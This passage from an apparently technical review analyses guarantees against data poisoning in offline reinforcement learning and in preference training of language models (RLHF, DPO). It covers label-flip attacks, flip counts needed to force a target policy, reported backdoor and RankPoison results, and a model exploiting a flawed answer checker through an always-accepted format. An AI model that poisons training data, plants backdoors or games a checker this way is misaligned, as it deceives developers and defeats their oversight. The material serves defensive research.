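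To certify actions, they train 50 policies with independent noise and take a vote. Unlike in COPA, an altered trajectory can slightly affect every policy but can't fully control any of them, so it can take more than 25 altered trajectories to reverse the vote. The table gives their results for DQN, including their own run of COPA with 50 parts.

| Environment | Training | Clean return | Trajectories withstood, average over states |
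|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | None certified |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | None certified |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
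| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

Noise is clearly better than voting in Freeway, but in Breakout it is hardly better when the two methods have similar clean returns. How much noise lowers the clean return also depends on the learning algorithm. With C51, another deep Q-learning method, noise level 2 reduced the clean return in Breakout from 389 to 103.

Liu and colleagues report that in Freeway their method keeps at least half the return with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. Most of this difference comes from the size of the datasets. Liu and colleagues' dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is about 70. COPA's figure is for Wu and colleagues' much larger dataset, where 0.008 per cent is about ten. The improvement is therefore about sevenfold in the number of trajectories, compared with about 900-fold in the percentages. It is still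 a real advance, since the return certificate also covers random environments, continuous actions and full-length episodes.

### Tests with false rewards

Both certificates hold even if the attacker alters everything in a trajectory, so they cover reward poisoning along with other kinds of poisoning. Liu and colleagues tested two attacks that change only rewards on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, with 2,000 training trajectories and noise level 2. The clean return was 96.5 without the defence and 87.0 with it.

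| False rewards | Share of trajectories | Average return | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 79.7 | 48.8 |
| Random | 20% | 75.9 | 23.2 |
| Sign reversed | 10% | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Sign reversed | 20% | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The floor applies to the expected return, averaged over the noise in training, so an individual policy could fall below it. In these tests, even the lowest return in any run was 56.4. But neither attack adapts to the defence, so a better attack might bring the return much closer to the floor.

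### Bounds for every dataset and certificates for one

Zhang and colleagues' bounds hold for every dataset with a given coverage and share of false records, and they compare the learner with a good policy. A certificate compares the learner only with what the same training would have produced from clean data, but it requires no linear model or assumption about coverage. It also gives the number of changes to the dataset that it covers.

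The difference is largest when coverage is poor. Suppose the shoe ad is better, but the platform's log has only ten views of it and 9,990 of the hotel ad. With 50 parts, at least 40 contain no shoe views, so the policies trained on them choose the hotel ad. The worse ad then wins the vote by at least 40 to 10, and this result withstands at least 14 changes. Zhang and colleagues' bound does reflect the poor coverage. Always showing the shoe ad has a κ of 1,000, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about matching that policy.

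Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues define their certificates for a clean dataset that an attacker might poison. A designer with only the poisoned version can still use an action certificate. If changing up to five items in the poisoned data cannot alter the action chosen by the vote, and the attacker changed at most five, training on the clean data would have led to the same action. The designer must still estimate how many changes the attacker made, just as Zhang and colleagues' learner must be given ε.

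A return certificate is harder to use in this situation because calculating it requires the true rewards. Liu and colleagues play 500 episodes in the real environment to estimate the clean return, and COPA's search needs the environment's true rewards and transitions. A designer with that access could measure the return of the policy trained on the poisoned data directly. For a medical system without a reliable simulator, that would mean trying the policy on patients. The certificate is more useful earlier, when a designer has trusted data and a safe simulator and wants to know how well a training method would withstand later poisoning.

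## Do the guarantees carry over to models trained on human preferences?

The guarantees carry over to learners that observe comparisons instead of rewards, as long as the reward is a linear function of known features and the attacker flips only a small share of the labels. For large language models, the same bounds are usually too weak to guarantee anything.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model's probabilities directly to the choices, without a separate reward model. An attacker can flip the labels that record which answer people chose, or insert new comparisons.

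### How flipped labels change an estimated reward

Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

If the reward of a is higher by 1, people choose a in 73.1 per cent of comparisons. A learner that observes a winning a share p of comparisons can estimate the difference in reward as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table shows how false labels change this estimate. Random flips affect labels for and against a at the same rate, while an attacker flips only labels that favour a.

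| Share of labels flipped | Random flips: wins for a | Estimated difference | Attack: wins for a | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 0.57 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| 30% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 43.1% | −0.28 |

Random flips shrink the difference but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. The attacker can reverse it by flipping just over 23 per cent of them. If comparisons of this kind make up 5 per cent of the dataset, the attacker needs to flip about 1.2 per cent of all labels.

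False labels distort the estimate more when people nearly agree. Flipping 1 per cent of the labels against a lowers an estimated difference of 1 by only 0.05, but it lowers a difference of 5 by 0.92. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, note that nearly all guarantees for RLHF contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. If D is the largest possible reward difference, this factor is

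$$E = 2 + e^{D} + e^{-D},$$

which is 5.1 for D = 1 and 150 for D = 5. Bounds for learners that observe rewards directly have no such factor.

### When the learner chooses what to compare

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions in each round and observes only which one wins. Its regret counts the shortfall of both actions. Since a flip always changes a label by 1, the corruption level C is the number of flipped labels.

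Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, adapted the uncertainty weights of He and colleagues to this problem. The reward is linear in d known features, and the adversary is strong. If the learner knows an upper limit C on the number of flips, its regret is at most of order

$$E\left(d\sqrt T + dC\right),$$

and a lower bound shows that the dependence on d, T and C is nearly the best possible. With five features and 1,000 flips, the corruption term is about 48,000 if rewards differ by at most 2, and about 2 million if they differ by up to 6. A second algorithm removes the exponential factor from the $\sqrt T$ term but not from the corruption term.

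A learner choosing from a finite list of K actions doesn't need features. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) assumes only that one action beats every other in direct comparison. Its regret bound, which Di and colleagues list as $C + \sum_i 1/\Delta_i + \sqrt K$ up to logarithms, holds against an adversary that can't see which pair the learner picked.

A designer may care more about the worst results than the average. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that maximises its average return over the worst share q of outcomes, with linear rewards and known transitions. The part of its regret bound that doesn't depend on corruption is larger than an ordinary learner's by a factor of $1/\sqrt q$, and the part due to corruption is larger by a factor of $1/q$. For the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, these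 factors are about 3 and 10, so focusing on the worst outcomes makes the guarantee more sensitive to flipped labels.

### Random errors in a fixed dataset

Language models mostly learn from preference datasets that someone else has already collected. If the errors in such a dataset are random and the learner knows their rate ε, it can remove their effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let L be DPO's loss for a comparison as labelled, and L′ its loss with the label reversed. Their method minimises

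$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For a comparison whose true loss is $L_0$ and whose reversed loss is $L_0'$, the label is correct with probability 1 − ε and false with probability ε. On average the terms with $L_0'$ cancel, and those with $L_0$ add up to

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_0 = L_0.$$

The estimate is noisier than with clean labels, so the learner needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped. That is 1.6 times as many for 10 per cent flips and 25 times as many for 40 per cent. The theorem about the resulting reward assumes log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. It also assumes that the starting model's answers cover every direction of the feature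 space. The original proof showed in general only that the loss in reward shrinks as $1/n^{1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues later improved this rate to $1/\sqrt n$.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

No correction of this kind can remove the effect of deliberate flips. Suppose a learner observes that *a* wins 63.1 per cent of comparisons and knows that the attacker flipped at most 10 per cent of the labels. The true share could be anything from 53.1 to 73.1 per cent, which puts the reward difference between 0.12 and 1.00. More data doesn't narrow this range if the attacker can still flip 10 per cent of the labels.

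Zhou and colleagues show that the method of Chowdhury and colleagues still gives a bound in this case, but the bound includes an error that no amount of data removes. The earlier paper *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for a stronger attacker, who can also alter the answers, and for tasks with states. Its learner repeatedly fits a reward to the share 1 − ε of comparisons that this reward explains best. It then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of all the rewards that fit the data nearly as well.

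The table shows how the lasting error grows with the share ε of false comparisons. It leaves out all other factors.

| Result | False data | Coverage the data must provide | Model | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, DPO | Random flips at a known rate | All features | Log-linear policy | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Chosen flips | All features | Linear reward | ε |
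| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Chosen flips | The policy used for comparison | Linear reward | √ε |
| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | Chosen flips | Every policy | Log-linear policy | √ε |
| Mandal and colleagues, RLHF | Chosen flips and altered answers | All features | Linear MDP | Nearly ε |
| Mandal and colleagues, RLHF | Chosen flips and altered answers | The target policy | Linear MDP | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
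| Mandal and colleagues, RLHF | Chosen flips and altered answers | The target policy, by a different measure | Linear MDP | √ε |

With one false comparison in 10,000, √ε is 0.01 and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is 0.1. The rates ε and √ε match the results of Zhang and colleagues for datasets with rewards, so apart from the factor E, learning from comparisons need not be harder than learning from rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that Mandal and colleagues' bound for full coverage omitted E because of an error in the proof. A version of Mandal and colleagues' paper dated July 2026 includes an exponential factor in the theorem but not in the summary table.

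DPO needs data that cover every policy because it has no pessimism, so it may favour an answer that the data provide little evidence about. *SquareχPO* (2025) presents a method that also works without a reward model but needs data that cover only a single policy. It allows nonlinear models and assumes that only the labels are corrupted.

Random label flips can make deliberate ones more harmful. Some systems flip labels at random to protect the privacy of the people who gave them. If the flip rate is 25 per cent, the flips halve the signal and the learner has to double it to compensate. If an attacker alters labels after the random flips, this correction also doubles the attacker's effect. If the attacker acts before them, the flips halve the attacker's effect and the correction restores it to its original size. Zhou and colleagues prove bounds that differ by exactly this factor, and they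 also found that the order matters in experiments with the language model GPT-2-large.

### How many flips a target policy requires

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated a minimum number of flips for an attacker who wants DPO to learn a particular policy. Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. With log-linear policies, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training stops at the target only if the flips cancel the gradient that the clean data produce there. If that gradient has length g, the attacker therefore needs at least

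$$\frac{g}{2\beta}$$

flips. Since g is a sum over all comparisons, it normally grows in proportion to the dataset. With 10,000 comparisons, an average gradient of length 0.02 and β = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 1,000 flips, and with 100,000 similar comparisons it needs 10,000. For some targets no set of flips works. Yang and colleagues report a similar result for inserted comparisons from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), where the number an attacker must add also grows in proportion to the original dataset.

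Because each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, a defence is also possible. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the learner discards the K comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient most, whether or not anyone flipped them. For any attack with at most K flips, the guarantee limits how much the trained policy can differ from the one DPO would have learned from clean labels. It assumes log-linear policies and parameters that stay within a fixed distance of their starting values.

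However, the bound that a defender can calculate from this guarantee is no better than the bound without the defence. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons would each shift the gradient by 1 if flipped, and the rest by 0.1. If an attacker flips 100 labels, the average gradient under plain DPO shifts by at most 0.010. Discarding the 100 influential comparisons limits the attacker's effect to 0.001, but the bound on the harm from losing their genuine information is 0.011, for a total of 0.012. The calculated total always exceeds the bound for plain DPO because that bound is one of its terms. The actual harm from discarding data may be much smaller, but measuring it requires clean labels.

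The experimental results are more encouraging when the attack targets influential comparisons. Yang and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of 160,000 comparisons of online comments and trained small models on fixed text features. When the flips hit the most influential comparisons, the defence reduced the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack with a target policy, the divergence was still 0.118 with the defence, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same extra penalty on parameter changes. With fewer flips, the information lost through the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

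### Damage measured in language models

Random labelling errors do little damage unless they are common. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons, 40 per cent of them with randomly flipped labels, to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. A separate model scored the reviews from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
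| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The correction had an advantage because it was given the flip rate. A simpler remedy, which trains the model to be less certain about every label, scored 0.83 with DPO, worse than using no remedy. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested random flips of up to 30 per cent on a dataset of safety judgements. Every method got worse as the share of flipped labels rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to it. The correction of Chowdhury and colleagues slowed the decline, but its performance still fell noticeably at the higher rates. The paper's own method, which limits how much conflicting or extreme comparisons can affect each training step, did best throughout, though the experiment doesn't show how it would perform against deliberately chosen flips.

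Deliberate poisoning can do damage with much less data. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in the PoisonBench benchmark, very small amounts of poisoned preference data can make models less helpful, less harmless and less truthful. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes this effect as log-linear in the share of poisoned data. On such a curve, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent adds as much damage as going from 1 to 10 per cent, so the first few poisoned examples matter most. The same paper describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator made models give noticeably longer answers without much other effect on their alignment, a change that an ordinary safety test could easily miss.

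The survey concludes that larger models are not inherently more resilient to poisoning and often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models, though it poisoned written reasoning that models learn to imitate, not preference labels. The attack's success rate rose from zero on clean data to over 80 per cent when 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

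An attacker's aim probably determines whether it needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The attack planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a specific trigger. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

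The minimum number of flips grows with the dataset because an attacker who wants to change a model's ordinary behaviour has to outweigh the genuine comparisons about that behaviour, and a larger dataset contains more of them. But no genuine comparisons involve a trigger that never occurs in the clean data, so fifty poisoned examples are the only evidence about it, whether the dataset has 10,000 entries or a million. If the same holds for preference labels, which the fine-tuning experiments didn't test, collecting more data protects against a general change in behaviour but not against a backdoor.

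### Automatic checkers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judges with a program that checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a checker that accepts wrong answers at one fixed rate and rejects correct ones at another. This is the same random channel as for false clicks, and a learner that knows both rates can correct for the errors.

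Cai and colleagues tested two corrections for checker errors, using both artificial errors and errors made by real checkers. Both corrections improved the models' reasoning, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. The researchers also let the system appeal rejections during training to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers.

However, a checker's mistakes are rarely independent of what the model does. Suppose the checker accepts only 2 per cent of wrong answers at first, but these all share a format that it always accepts. A model that uses this format can earn a reward of 1 every time, even if it solves only 60 per cent of problems without it. As training makes the format more common, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts rises from 2 per cent towards 100. Correcting for the original rate doesn't help, because every accepted answer still gets the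 full reward. The format acts like a corrupt state in Everitt and colleagues' model, and so does a checker that an attacker has altered to accept certain answers. In both cases the designer needs some independently verified results, which Cai and colleagues' correction for random errors doesn't provide.

### Which assumptions fit a large language model

The limit on each change holds because a label has only two values, so no single flip can have the effect of a reward of minus 500. A limit on the share of false labels can also be realistic. If 200 annotators each contribute the same number of comparisons and one of them is malicious, that person controls 0.5 per cent of the labels. A company that collects ratings from anonymous users has no such limit. It can't easily establish one by checking a sample of labels, because honest people also disagree. In the Bradley–Terry example, 27 per cent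 of genuine labels favour the worse answer.

That model is only an approximation for language models, since people with different values don't share a single reward function. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their correction also works with some other preference models, but it still assumes random flips.

The assumption of fixed features fits these models less well. It would hold if developers trained only a model's last layer. Ordinary training also changes the features, so the effect of flipping a label depends on the model's current parameters, and a defender can't calculate it in advance. Chowdhury and colleagues give an error bound for neural networks, but it doesn't shrink to zero with more data, even if every label is correct.

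Full coverage fails in practice even where linearity holds. With d features of bounded size, the coverage measure ξ is at most 1/d, and the lasting error in Zhou and colleagues' bound is of order Eε/ξ. With the 384 features Yang and colleagues used and rewards that differ by at most 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the attacker flips about one label in 2,000, ignoring constants. Large language models have thousands of features, so the tolerable share of flipped labels is even smaller.

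The defences with guarantees against flips chosen by an attacker have been tested only on a small scale. Mandal and colleagues ran theirs on a simulated grid and describe fine-tuning a large language model as an interesting but challenging next step. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on nothing larger than small nonlinear models. It is still unknown how these defences would perform against an attacker who knows them and targets a full-sized language model.

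These offline guarantees for RLHF and DPO concern the average reward over ordinary prompts, so a model could satisfy even a much tighter bound and still have a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, giving the worst possible answer every time lowers the average reward by at most a millionth of the largest possible loss on a single prompt.
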